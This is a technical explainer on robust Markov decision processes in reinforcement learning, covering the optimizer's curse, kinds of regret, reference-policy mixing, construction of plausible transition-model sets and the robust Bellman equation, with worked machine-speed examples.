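# Worst-case planning over transition models and mixing with a reference policy in reinforcement learning: regret, conservatism and failure under misspecification

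## Markov decision processes, plausible models, regret and reference policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model from 1950s operations research in which chance and the agent's choices together determine what happens next. Finding the best behaviour is routine when the planner knows the probability of each outcome. Usually the planner has only estimates from a limited record of past behaviour, and a way of acting that looks excellent under those estimates can do badly in the real environment.

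A planner can guard against errors in its estimates in two ways. It can consider all the models of the environment that are plausible given the data and choose the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. Or it can mix the learned policy with one that is already trusted or simply random. Both methods reduce return when the estimates are right, and most of the theory concerns how large that loss is and what the planner gains in exchange.

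### States, actions and returns

A Markov decision process has a set of states and a set of actions. In each period the agent observes the current state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The function $P$ is the transition model. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

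The lecture notes of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, score a policy by its discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the process stops after each period, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ a rough measure of how far ahead the planner looks, the effective horizon. The finite-horizon return adds up the rewards of a fixed number of periods, usually without discounting, and suits tasks that come in separate episodes.

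A machine has two states, running and broken. While it runs, the operator chooses a speed. Slow running earns 1 per period and never breaks the machine. Full speed earns 4 per period and breaks it with probability 0.1 each period. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. With discount factor $\gamma=0.9$, the return of slow running is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The return $V$ of full speed satisfies $V=4+0.9\times0.9\,V$, so $V=4/0.19\approx21.05$, and full speed is the better policy.

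If the true probability of a breakdown at full speed is 0.8, the return of full speed falls to $4/0.82\approx4.88$, less than half that of slow running. Over a horizon of three periods, though, full speed still earns $4+0.8+0.16=4.96$, against 3 for slow running. The same error in the transition model therefore changes the best choice for a far-sighted planner but not for one who plans only three periods ahead.

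### Why an optimised policy disappoints

The nominal model, $\hat P$, is the transition model estimated from observed frequencies. If the operator treats it as the truth and follows the best policy for it, the estimation errors do not cancel, because the operator acts on overestimates of return but mostly not on underestimates. Suppose the true breakdown probability is 0.1 and the operator tries full speed ten times. With probability 0.35 the machine never breaks, so the estimated breakdown probability is zero and the estimated return is 40, nearly twice the true return. If the machine instead breaks unusually often, full speed looks poor and the operator avoids it.

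Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every single estimate is unbiased. The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out, takes one line. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate; let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_k - v_k \;\ge\; \hat v_k - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j .$$

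The first step holds because $v_j\ge v_k$, and the second because $\hat v_k\ge\hat v_j$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more. For options of equal true value with independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the estimate with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It is smaller when the true values differ, falling to 0.22 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. Positively correlated errors also reduce it.

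A Markov decision process with ten states and four actions in each has over a million deterministic policies for a planner to choose from. Their estimated returns depend on the same estimated transitions, so the errors are correlated and the figures for independent options do not apply, but choosing the policy with the highest estimate still tends to favour overestimated ones. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that optimisation can systematically exploit prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. In reinforcement learning this is usually called model exploitation, which *RENEW* (2026) describes as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misestimates and collecting returns there that do not transfer to the true environment.

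*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two transition models exploitable if some pair of policies is ranked one way under the first and the opposite way under the second. In the machine example, full speed is ahead of slow running by 11.05 when the breakdown probability is 0.1 and behind by 5.12 when it is 0.8. The main theorem shows that such reversals are nearly unavoidable. If the planner may use any randomised policy, neither model gives every policy the same value, and the two models do not rank all policies identically, then some pair must be reversed. This also holds among nearly optimal policies alone.

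So what matters is how large the reversals get. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state distributions, that is, the most by which they can disagree on the probability of any set of next states. No pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as the effective horizon stays within

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}\Big).$$

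When $\varepsilon=1$, the top reward for one period, the limit is 11 periods with $\delta=0.01$ and 6 with $\delta=0.04$. Such accuracy is hard to achieve in a model with many rarely visited states, and a planner who wants to look a hundred periods ahead will seldom have it.

### Planning against a plausible set

Instead of trusting $\hat P$, the planner can work with a plausible set $\mathcal P$ of transition models and solve

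$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P).$$

The solution is called the robust policy, and a Markov decision process with such a set is called a robust Markov decision process. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the planner commits to a policy, then an imagined adversary picks the model in $\mathcal P$ that gives that policy the lowest return. If the set contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability. This guarantee is the method's appeal, and it depends entirely on the set. For arbitrary sets, even the inner minimisation can be computationally intractable, so most work assumes rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately at each state, or at each state and action.

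Between 1939 and 1950, Abraham Wald developed the rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcome. Satia and Lave wrote the first paper on robust Markov decision processes in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that versions of ordinary dynamic programming still solve the problem under suitable assumptions about the set of plausible transition models.

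### Four kinds of regret

Worst-case return does not distinguish a bad policy from an environment in which every policy does badly, as Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Regret instead compares a policy with some alternative, and the literature uses the word for several such comparisons.

Plain regret is the return lost against the best policy for the true model $P^*$:

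$$\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P^*)-R(\pi,P^*).$$

When an agent learns online and plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret is the sum of these losses over the episodes.

Baseline regret compares a policy $\pi$ with a known reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the one now in use, instead of with the best policy. In a model $P$ it equals $R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P)-R(\pi,P)$, which is negative when $\pi$ improves on $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy that minimizes the largest baseline regret over the plausible set.

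Minimax regret goes back to the best policy as the standard, but takes a separate best policy for each plausible model. The planner solves

$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big(\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)\Big).$$

Engelen and colleagues call the inner quantity "robust regret". Their example is an actuator with an unknown slip level $p$ between 0 and 1, for which a calibration $c$ succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The best single calibration, $c=1/2$, has a success probability up to 1/4 lower than the calibration that matches the true slip. Keeping three calibrations ready (0, 1/2 and 1) and using the best of them once the slip is known cuts this maximum gap to 1/16, so much of minimax regret comes from having to commit before the evidence is in.

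Robust online regret is again a sum over episodes, but it compares worst cases with worst cases. If $W(\pi)$ is the lowest return that policy $\pi$ has in any plausible model, the regret is

$$\sum_{k}\Big(\max_{\pi}W(\pi)-W(\pi_k)\Big).$$

A learner keeps regret under the worst plausible model low by choosing policies that perform well in that model, regardless of their return in the model that generates the data.

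These differ enough to lead to four different policies. We can show this by adding two speeds to the machine: standard, which earns 2 per period and is now in use, and brisk, which earns 3. The plausible set contains two models. In model A, which is also the nominal model, the breakdown probabilities are 0.05 at standard speed, 0.08 at brisk and 0.1 at full. In model B they are 0.12, 0.3 and 0.8. Slow speed is safe in both models.

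| Speed | Return in A | Return in B | Regret if A is true | Largest baseline regret | Largest loss against the best speed | Shortfall in worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10.00 | 10.00 | 11.05 | 3.79 | 11.05 | 0.00 |
| Standard (reference) | 13.79 | 9.62 | 7.26 | 0.00 | 7.26 | 0.38 |
| Brisk | 17.44 | 8.11 | 3.61 | 1.51 | 3.61 | 1.89 |
| Full | 21.05 | 4.88 | 0.00 | 4.74 | 5.12 | 5.12 |

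An operator who knew that model A was true would run the machine at full speed. An operator who minimises the largest baseline regret would keep the standard speed, because every other speed does worse than standard in one of the two models. Brisk speed has the smallest maximum loss, and slow speed has the best worst case. Over a hundred machines that follow model A, running them all at full speed gives a total regret of zero and a total robust online regret of 512. Running them all slowly gives a total regret of 1,105 and a total robust online regret of zero.

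The table covers only fixed speeds. An operator who picks full speed at random in one period out of ten, and brisk otherwise, lowers the largest loss from 3.61 to 3.22. Randomising between policies can therefore reduce the largest loss, even without assuming that one of them is safer.

### Conservatism as a quantity

People often call a cautious policy "too conservative" without saying compared with what. A usable definition takes the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best for the nominal model, which is what the planner would have run without protection, and measures the return that the protected policy $\pi$ gives up in the true model:

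$$R(\hat\pi,P^*)-R(\pi,P^*).$$

The figure is negative when the protection was needed. Since $P^*$ is unknown in advance, the planner can compute the figure at $\hat P$ instead and compare it with the gain in worst-case return.

In the machine example, $\hat\pi$ is full speed. Switching to brisk lowers the return in model A by 3.61 and raises the worst-case return by 3.23, which is reasonable for anyone who takes model B seriously. Switching from full speed to slow lowers the return in model A by 11.05 and raises the worst-case return by 5.12. The last step, from standard to slow, accounts for 3.79 of that loss but only 0.38 of the gain. A planner who solves the max-min problem still takes that step, because the objective does not include returns in the better model.

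Conservatism can also mean refusing improvements. The operator who stays at standard speed because brisk speed would lose 1.51 in model B forgoes a gain of 3.65 if model A is true.

### The reference policy and its three uses

A reference policy can be anything the planner is able to run without further learning: a hospital's current treatment rule, a hand-written controller, last year's pricing scheme. Mixing it with a learned policy $\pi$ gives

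$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)=\lambda\,\pi(a\mid s)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

where the mixing weight $\lambda$ is the probability of following the learned policy. The uniform policy, which takes every available action with equal probability, is the special case that requires no knowledge of the task. The reference need not be the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data, although in practice the two often coincide.

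The reference policy serves as a fallback where confidence in the learned policy is low. Petrik and colleagues want to use the learned policy in states where the model is accurate or the improvement is large, and the reference policy everywhere else. A policy with a long record suits this role because the data usually describe its consequences well. The uniform policy has no such record, and in the machine example it returns 16.47 in model A but only 6.68 in model B, well below the standard speed's 9.62.

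A uniform random policy can limit damage. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) constructs two possible environments with two states and the actions "stay" and "switch". Staying always gives a reward of 0. Switching gives 1 in the first environment and $-c$ in the second, which has probability $\varepsilon$. Always switching is optimal with probability $1-\varepsilon$, but its expected reward per period, $(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon c$, is negative when $c>1/\varepsilon-1$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $c=199$, that expected reward is $-1$, while the uniform policy gets $-0.5$ because it switches half as often. Always staying would get 0, so the example supports random action only as a way to reduce the losses from a dangerous policy.

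The reference policy sets the return that a new policy must match before it is deployed. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true return is at least that of the reference. A common test accepts a new policy only if its worst return over the plausible set is at least the reference's best return over the same set. The standard speed would fail this test against itself, because its worst return is 9.62 and its best is 13.79. Comparing both policies within the same model avoids this problem.

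The third use is exploration, for which a trusted policy can be the wrong choice. An operator who always runs at standard speed never observes what happens at full speed. If the plausible set contains only models A and B, that operator could still infer the risk at full speed, because the two models also differ at standard speed (0.05 against 0.12) and enough breakdowns would show which one is true. If the risk at full speed could vary independently of the risk at standard speed, running at standard speed would never reveal it. An operator who follows the uniform policy in a tenth of the running periods tries each of the four speeds in at least 2.5 per cent of them, and can eventually estimate every risk directly. If B is the true model, those trials lower the return per machine from 9.62 to 9.13.

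## Building the set of plausible transition models

A plausible set that is too small may leave out the true model, while one that is too large makes the planner guard against environments that the data have already ruled out. Most methods build the set by counting the observed transitions, forming the nominal model from the counts, and choosing a distance measure between models and a radius.

### Counts, the nominal model and the radius

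Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that the next state was $s'$. The nominal model is the observed frequency:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives an example in which ten trials of an action lead to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times, so the nominal probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A Bayesian planner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Using a flat prior is equivalent to adding one observation of each next state, so the posterior mean is 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13, or about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46.

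The most common distance is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. It runs from 0 to 2 and equals twice the total variation distance. The plausible set then contains every model whose next-state probabilities lie within a radius $e(s,a)$ of the nominal ones, for each state and action. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Petrik and colleagues set the radius to

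$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{S\,A\,2^S}{\delta}},$$

and the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of a single group exceeds its true probability by more than $e/2$ with probability at most $\exp(-Ne^2/2)$. There are $2^S$ possible groups, so the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most $2^S\exp(-Ne^2/2)$. We set this bound equal to $\delta/(SA)$ so that the failure probabilities over all states and actions add up to at most $\delta$, and solving for $e$ gives the formula. This argument assumes a fixed number of independent draws for each state and action. The radius must be slightly larger if the data come from an agent that chose its actions as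 it learned.

For ten states, four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is about 0.52 with 100 observations of each state-action pair, 0.165 with 1,000 and 0.0165 with 100,000. Reducing the radius by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as much data. In the example with ten trials and three next states, the radius at 90 per cent confidence is 1.05, so the set still contains a large share of all possible distributions.

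The factor $2^S$ makes the radius grow with the square root of the number of states, as Russel and Petrik note in the published version of *Beyond Confidence Regions*. With 1,000 states instead of ten, a radius of 0.165 takes about 52,000 observations of each state-action pair. A planner who knows in advance how the states rank by value can replace $2^S$ with $S$, because only groups made up of the best or worst states then matter. With 1,000 states and 1,000 observations of each pair, this cuts the radius from 1.19 to 0.19. Planners seldom know the ranking, but the comparison shows how much of the radius protects against errors that would not change the return.

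Another common construction gives each transition probability its own interval. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker treat the $N(s,a)$ observed transitions as trials that succeed if they reach a given next state. They compute a standard binomial confidence interval for each next state and divide $\delta$ among all the intervals. If the data never contain an action in some state, every next state gets the interval from 0 to 1. The set is therefore tight for state-action pairs that the behaviour policy visited often and barely constrains the probabilities elsewhere.

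### How an error in the model becomes an error in return

Take a fixed policy and two transition models $P_1$ and $P_2$. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ list the policy's return from each starting state under the two models, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ now stand for the state-to-state probabilities when the agent follows the policy. Each list satisfies $V_i=r+\gamma P_iV_i$, that is, the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

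$$V_1-V_2=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}(P_1-P_2)V_2 .$$

The matrix $(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}$ gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state, and these add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. On each visit, the expected value of the next state differs between the two models by at most their L1 distance times the largest possible value, which is $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Multiplying this bound by the total discounted visits gives a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

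One more factor of 2 enters because the true model and another member of the set can lie on opposite sides of the nominal model, up to $2e$ apart. For any model $P$ in the set, Petrik and colleagues obtain

$$|R(\pi,P^*)-R(\pi,P)|\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\bar e_\pi ,$$

where $\bar e_\pi$ is the radius averaged over the states that the policy visits in the true environment, with earlier visits counting for more.

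With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the constant is 180. At 1,000 observations per state-action pair, the bound is 29.7, which is uninformative because all returns lie between $-10$ and $10$ and so differ by at most 20. At 100,000 observations, the bound is 2.97. Bringing it below 1 requires about 880,000 observations of each of the forty state-action pairs. With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant rises to 19,800, and the bound at 100,000 observations is still 327, although returns span only 200.

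The real error is usually much smaller. The machine from the first section returns 21.05 at full speed if the breakdown probability is 0.1, and 4.88 if it is 0.8. In the first model it runs for 5.26 discounted periods, and in each of them the expected value of the next state differs by $0.7\times4.88=3.41$ between the two models. The identity above gives $0.9\times5.26\times3.41\approx16.17$, which is exactly the difference in return. The inequality gives 265, even without the extra factor of 2. This is sixteen times too large, mainly because the inequality allows for next states worth 40, while the best one here is worth 4.88. The bound is useful for seeing how errors scale with the horizon and the data, but a planner who needs a guarantee for a particular policy should compute that policy's worst case over the set directly.

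Because $\bar e_\pi$ is an average, a policy that stays where data are plentiful has a small error even if the model is poor elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues bound the loss of the policy that is best in the nominal model only through the largest radius over all states and actions, since nothing prevents that policy from visiting those where the model is least certain.

### What different distances allow

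The choice of distance determines which errors the adversary may use. Suppose that in 100 trials an action led 90 times to a good next state (worth 10), 10 times to a mediocre one (worth 8) and never to a disastrous one (worth 0). The nominal expected value is 9.80. The table shows the worst expected value under four kinds of set, with radii small enough that every set fits inside the total variation ball.

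| Set around the nominal probabilities $\hat p$ | Worst expected value | Probability of the disastrous state | Finding the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.1 | 8.80 | 0.100 | Sort next states by value |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\hat p$ at most 0.02 | 9.67 | 0 | Search over one number |
| Chi-squared divergence from $\hat p$ at most 0.04 | 9.68 | 0 | Closed formula if the radius is small |
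| Likelihood at least $e^{-2}$ of its maximum | 9.59 | 0.017 | Search over one number |

In a total variation ball, the adversary moves probability from the best next states to the worst one, even if the data contain no transition to it. Finding this worst case takes little computation, and the resulting plans are very cautious.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/\hat p_i)$, is infinite if $p$ gives positive probability to a next state that has zero probability under $\hat p$, so the adversary can only make observed bad outcomes more frequent. The worst distribution multiplies each $\hat p_i$ by a factor proportional to $e^{-V_i/\lambda}$, where $V_i$ is the value of next state $i$ and $\lambda$ is found by search.

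The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_i (p_i-\hat p_i)^2/\hat p_i$, has the same restriction. If the radius $\rho$ is small enough to leave all probabilities positive, the worst-case expected value is the nominal expected value minus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, so the planner penalizes variance under the nominal model.

A likelihood set contains the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. For a single state and action, it is a Kullback–Leibler ball with the two distributions swapped, which changes the next states that a model in the set can include or rule out. A model that gives the disastrous state a probability of 1.7 per cent stays in the set because it fits 100 trials without a disaster reasonably well. A model that rules out the mediocre state is excluded because that state occurred in the trials.

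The same idea extends to a whole class of models, where the set of surviving models is often called a version space. A single likelihood threshold for the entire data set gives the adversary one budget to divide across all states. This avoids some of the pessimism of separate balls but makes the worst case harder to find. Petrik and Russell object that likelihood sets need complex modelling and lack finite-sample guarantees.

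In their experiments, Russel and Petrik keep the simple L1 ball but forbid next states that the data do not contain, to make concentration bounds less conservative. This restriction is risky with little data, because a next state that never occurred in 20 trials could still have a probability as high as 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence.

The choice of distance also affects how much data is needed for learning. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) studies transition models that are mixtures of $d$ known components with unknown weights, and places the plausible set around the weights. With $K$ recorded episodes of length $H$, its algorithm's shortfall in worst-case return is at most of order $dH^2/\sqrt K$ for total variation, times a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. For chi-squared, $H^2$ becomes $H^2+\sqrt\rho H^3$.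 For Kullback–Leibler, the bound has an additional factor $e^{H/\underline\lambda}/\rho$, where $\underline\lambda$ is an assumed lower limit on the number in the search described above. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that Kullback–Leibler sets need exponentially more data, but they give a planner with long episodes a reason to prefer total variation.

### Rectangular sets and their price

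The sets so far treat every state and action separately. Such a set is called state-action rectangular, or (s,a)-rectangular, and has the form

$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P_{s,a},$$

which means that any combination of plausible choices at the individual pairs is itself a plausible model. A set is state rectangular, or s-rectangular, if $\mathcal P=\prod_s\mathcal P_s$. The adversary still chooses separately in each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked.

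For the machine with models A and B, all the uncertainty is in the running state, so the set is s-rectangular. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, because the adversary cannot combine model A's breakdown risk at standard speed with model B's at full speed. This restriction does not change the worst-case return, since B is worse at every speed that carries any risk.

Rectangularity makes the planning problem tractable, as the next section explains, but it can make the set far too pessimistic. Suppose a courier's route crosses two bridges, and the wind helps on one and hinders on the other. The probability of crossing the first is $p$ and of crossing the second $1.5-p$, with $p$ anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The courier arrives with probability $p(1.5-p)$, which is never below 0.54. A rectangular set ignores the link between the bridges and allows both probabilities to be 0.6 at once, which gives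 $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. If another route succeeds with probability 0.5, the planner will choose it, although it is worse than the bridges for every possible wind. If the route instead has ten bridges, alternating between the two kinds, the true worst-case probability of arriving is 0.046, but the rectangular set gives 0.006.

The same happens when the errors are independent. If each of ten estimates has a 5 per cent chance of being as wrong as the adversary assumes, the probability that all ten are that wrong is about $10^{-13}$, but a rectangular set still includes this combination among the plausible models.

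A non-rectangular set can exclude such combinations, but computing with it may be infeasible. Grand-Clément shows that even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a round trip through a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. A traveller earns 1 whenever he is in the starting town, and an adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities on the roads into it.

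The second condition links the states. The adversary's aim is to delay the traveller's arrival back at the start. With $n$ towns, the discounted return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this value only if the round trip exists. An efficient method for finding the worst case would therefore also solve the road problem efficiently. With general sets, the best policy may also have to depend on the entire history.

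Researchers have looked for sets between the two extremes. Some limit the number of states in which the probabilities may differ from the nominal model. Others assume that a few common factors drive all transitions and let the adversary change only those factors. Liu and Xu use a milder variant in which the adversary may choose new mixture weights separately at each state and action. Their set therefore remains rectangular, but it excludes distributions that no mixture of the components could produce. In their example with three next states and two components, the plausible distributions form a short line segment, while the smallest total variation ball around it is an octagon.

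Schnitzer and colleagues measure the benefit of using known links between transitions. In one of their test problems, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the probability of success at each position is a known combination of the two unknown reliabilities. Their method first computes an ordinary confidence interval for each transition probability. It then finds all pairs of reliabilities that are consistent with every interval. For each transition, the new interval runs from the smallest to the largest probability that these pairs allow.

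Suppose the intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 for each of two reliabilities and 0.55 to 0.75 for their average. The average cannot exceed 0.6, because neither reliability can. Each reliability must also be at least 0.5, because otherwise the average could not reach 0.55. All three intervals therefore shrink without new data.

After 100,000 simulated missions, the ordinary intervals bounded the best policy's probability of success only between 0 and 0.797. The new intervals put it between 0.488 and 0.515 and took 115 seconds to compute instead of 92. In an aircraft problem, the range shrank from 0.670–0.814 to 0.719–0.767. A tighter version of the method, which lets the adversary choose a new pair of reliabilities at each state and action, narrowed this to 0.725–0.761 but took eight times as long, and on the rover it did not finish in two hours.

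All these sets are still rectangular. Most of the improvement came from using the links to estimate the intervals. The planner could then drop the links and solve an ordinary rectangular problem. The improvement depends on knowing the correct formula, and if the set of consistent reliabilities is empty, the formula may be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues did not solve the fully linked problem, so the remaining loss from rectangularity is unknown.

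### Bayesian sets that are not confidence regions

A Bayesian planner can compute the radius from the posterior by drawing many models from it, measuring how far each lies from the average and taking the smallest radius that leaves out at most a share $\delta/(SA)$ of them. The resulting credible region holds with a stated probability over models, given the data actually collected, and is only as trustworthy as the prior. A concentration bound instead holds whatever the true model is, with a stated probability over the data that might have been collected.

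Petrik and Russell argued in 2019 that even a credible region is larger than it needs to be. If the true model is in the set, the worst-case return is a valid lower bound for every policy and every list of state values at once, but planning requires a valid bound for only one policy and its list of state values $v$.

Let $g(v)$ be a number chosen so that the true expected value of the next state exceeds it with the required posterior probability. The set only needs to contain some distribution $p$ with $p^{\mathsf T}v\le g(v)$, because the worst case in the set is then at most $g(v)$. The set can therefore give 95 per cent confidence in the return even if the probability that it contains the true model is much lower than 95 per cent.

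The set depends on $v$, but $v$ also depends on the set. RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions) therefore starts with a guess for $v$, builds the smallest L1 balls that are safe for it, and solves the planning problem. If the balls are not safe for the resulting values, the algorithm adds those values to the list that the balls must be safe for, enlarges the balls and tries again. This process may never finish, so the published version switches to credible regions after 100 rounds. The argument also holds only in the Bayesian setting, where the computed values are fixed once the data are fixed.

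The simulations compared the methods at a target confidence of 95 per cent. In the simplest test, a single action led to one of five next states with known values. Credible regions gave tighter estimates than concentration bounds, and RSVF gave tighter ones still. The estimated return was too high in about 5 per cent of the RSVF runs, as intended, and in none of the runs with the other two methods, which were therefore more conservative than the target required.

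In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, credible regions with a flat prior did only slightly better than concentration bounds, while RSVF did clearly better than both. Credible regions also did well in a model of population growth with an informative prior. No robust method overestimated the return in either of these full planning problems, so RSVF was still too cautious, probably partly because it kept (s,a)-rectangular sets.

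Later work changed the shape of the sets. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) replaces the L1 distance with a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i|p_i-\bar p_i|$ around the posterior average $\bar p$, so that a planner can allow larger errors for some next states than for others. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) gives Bayesian and concentration-based ways to choose the size of such sets.

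Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) found in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that weighted credible regions remain too large, and their method does not construct an explicit set. For each action, it draws models from the posterior, computes the expected value of the next state under each model, and uses a low percentile of these values.

Lobo and colleagues illustrate the gain from the percentile method with an action that has three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and $-1$. The posterior is equivalent to 10, 10 and 1 observations of these outcomes, so the bad outcome has an average probability of 0.048. At 80 per cent confidence, the credible region has a radius of 0.277, and its worst member gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18. The guaranteed return is then 0.025. For the percentile method, they report 0.17, and an exact calculation gives 0.15. Under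 the posterior, the probability of the bad outcome exceeds 0.18 in only about 2 per cent of cases, so the credible region is much more conservative than 80 per cent confidence requires.

A region that contains 95 per cent of the posterior extends further than is needed for a 95 per cent lower limit on one expected value, and the gap widens with the number of next states. With plenty of data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution, and the region reaches 4.1 standard deviations from the centre when there are ten next states and 11.1 when there are a hundred. The lower limit needs only 1.6 standard deviations, however many next states there are.

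### Estimation error and a changed environment

All of these radii describe uncertainty from limited data, and they shrink towards zero as observations accumulate. The environment may also change between training and deployment. A robot that learns in a simulator will meet different friction in the real world, and more simulated data will not help estimate the difference. Liu and Xu study the case where all the data come from a source environment and the policy must work in a target environment. The radius $\rho$ is then a judgement about how much the target could differ from the source. More source data give a more accurate centre for the set but do not change $\rho$.

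If both kinds of uncertainty are present, their L1 radii add. With an estimation radius of 0.165 and an allowance of 0.2 for change, the total is 0.365. A hundred times more data would reduce it to 0.2165, but no amount of data would reduce it below 0.2. The 95 per cent confidence applies only to the estimation part. The assumption that the target environment lies within $\rho$ cannot be tested with source data.

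The distinction can decide which policy the planner chooses. Suppose the machine's operator knows that slow running is safe and has estimated a breakdown probability of 0.1 at full speed. Full speed has the better worst case as long as the highest plausible breakdown probability is below 0.333. If estimation error is the only concern, the L1 formula with two states, two speeds and $\delta=0.05$ puts that probability below 0.333 after about 53 trials. If the operator believes that the new site could raise the breakdown probability by 0.25, the worst case is 0.35, and the robust policy is to run slowly however many trials the old site provides.

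## Finding the policy with the best worst case

The machine's operator can see that the worst case is the highest plausible breakdown probability. In larger problems, the worst model depends on which rewards the policy pursues, because its transitions lead the agent away from them. Checking every combination of policy and model is impossible, but if the set of models is rectangular, the planner can work on one state at a time.

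### The robust Bellman equation

Let $v(s)$ be the highest worst-case return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. For an (s,a)-rectangular set, these values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, in which a state's value is the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. The minimum means that each action is evaluated under its least favourable plausible transition probabilities.

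Robust value iteration starts from any guess for $v$, substitutes it into the right-hand side and uses the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most $c$ in every state, the expected values of the next state also differ by at most $c$ for any action and plausible model. Discounting reduces this bound to $\gamma c$, and taking minima and maxima cannot increase the difference. The guesses therefore converge to a unique solution, and each round multiplies the error by $\gamma$ or less. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds with $\gamma=0.9$ and 459 with $\gamma=0.99$.

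Suppose the machine's breakdown probability at full speed lies anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and slow running is safe. Starting from zero, the running machine's estimated value is 4, 6.52 and 8.11 after the first three rounds. It converges to $4/0.37=10.81$, so full speed is slightly better than slow running, which is worth 10. If the planner stops early, when every value is correct to within $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy's worst-case return is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the best possible, which is $18\varepsilon$ here.

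The equation minimises separately at each state and action, so it is valid only if the separate minimisers together form a plausible model, which rectangularity guarantees. For a fixed policy, Grand-Clément treats the adversary's problem as a Markov decision process in which the adversary observes the state, chooses the next-state probabilities and receives the negative of the agent's reward. A policy in any Markov decision process can combine any choice in one state with any choice in another, and a rectangular set lets the adversary do the same.

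Without rectangularity the equation still has a unique solution, but it can describe an adversary with more power than the set allows, as in the example of the courier's two bridges. Grand-Clément also proves a converse, that a closed convex set must be s-rectangular if the equation is correct for all rewards, starting states and discount factors.

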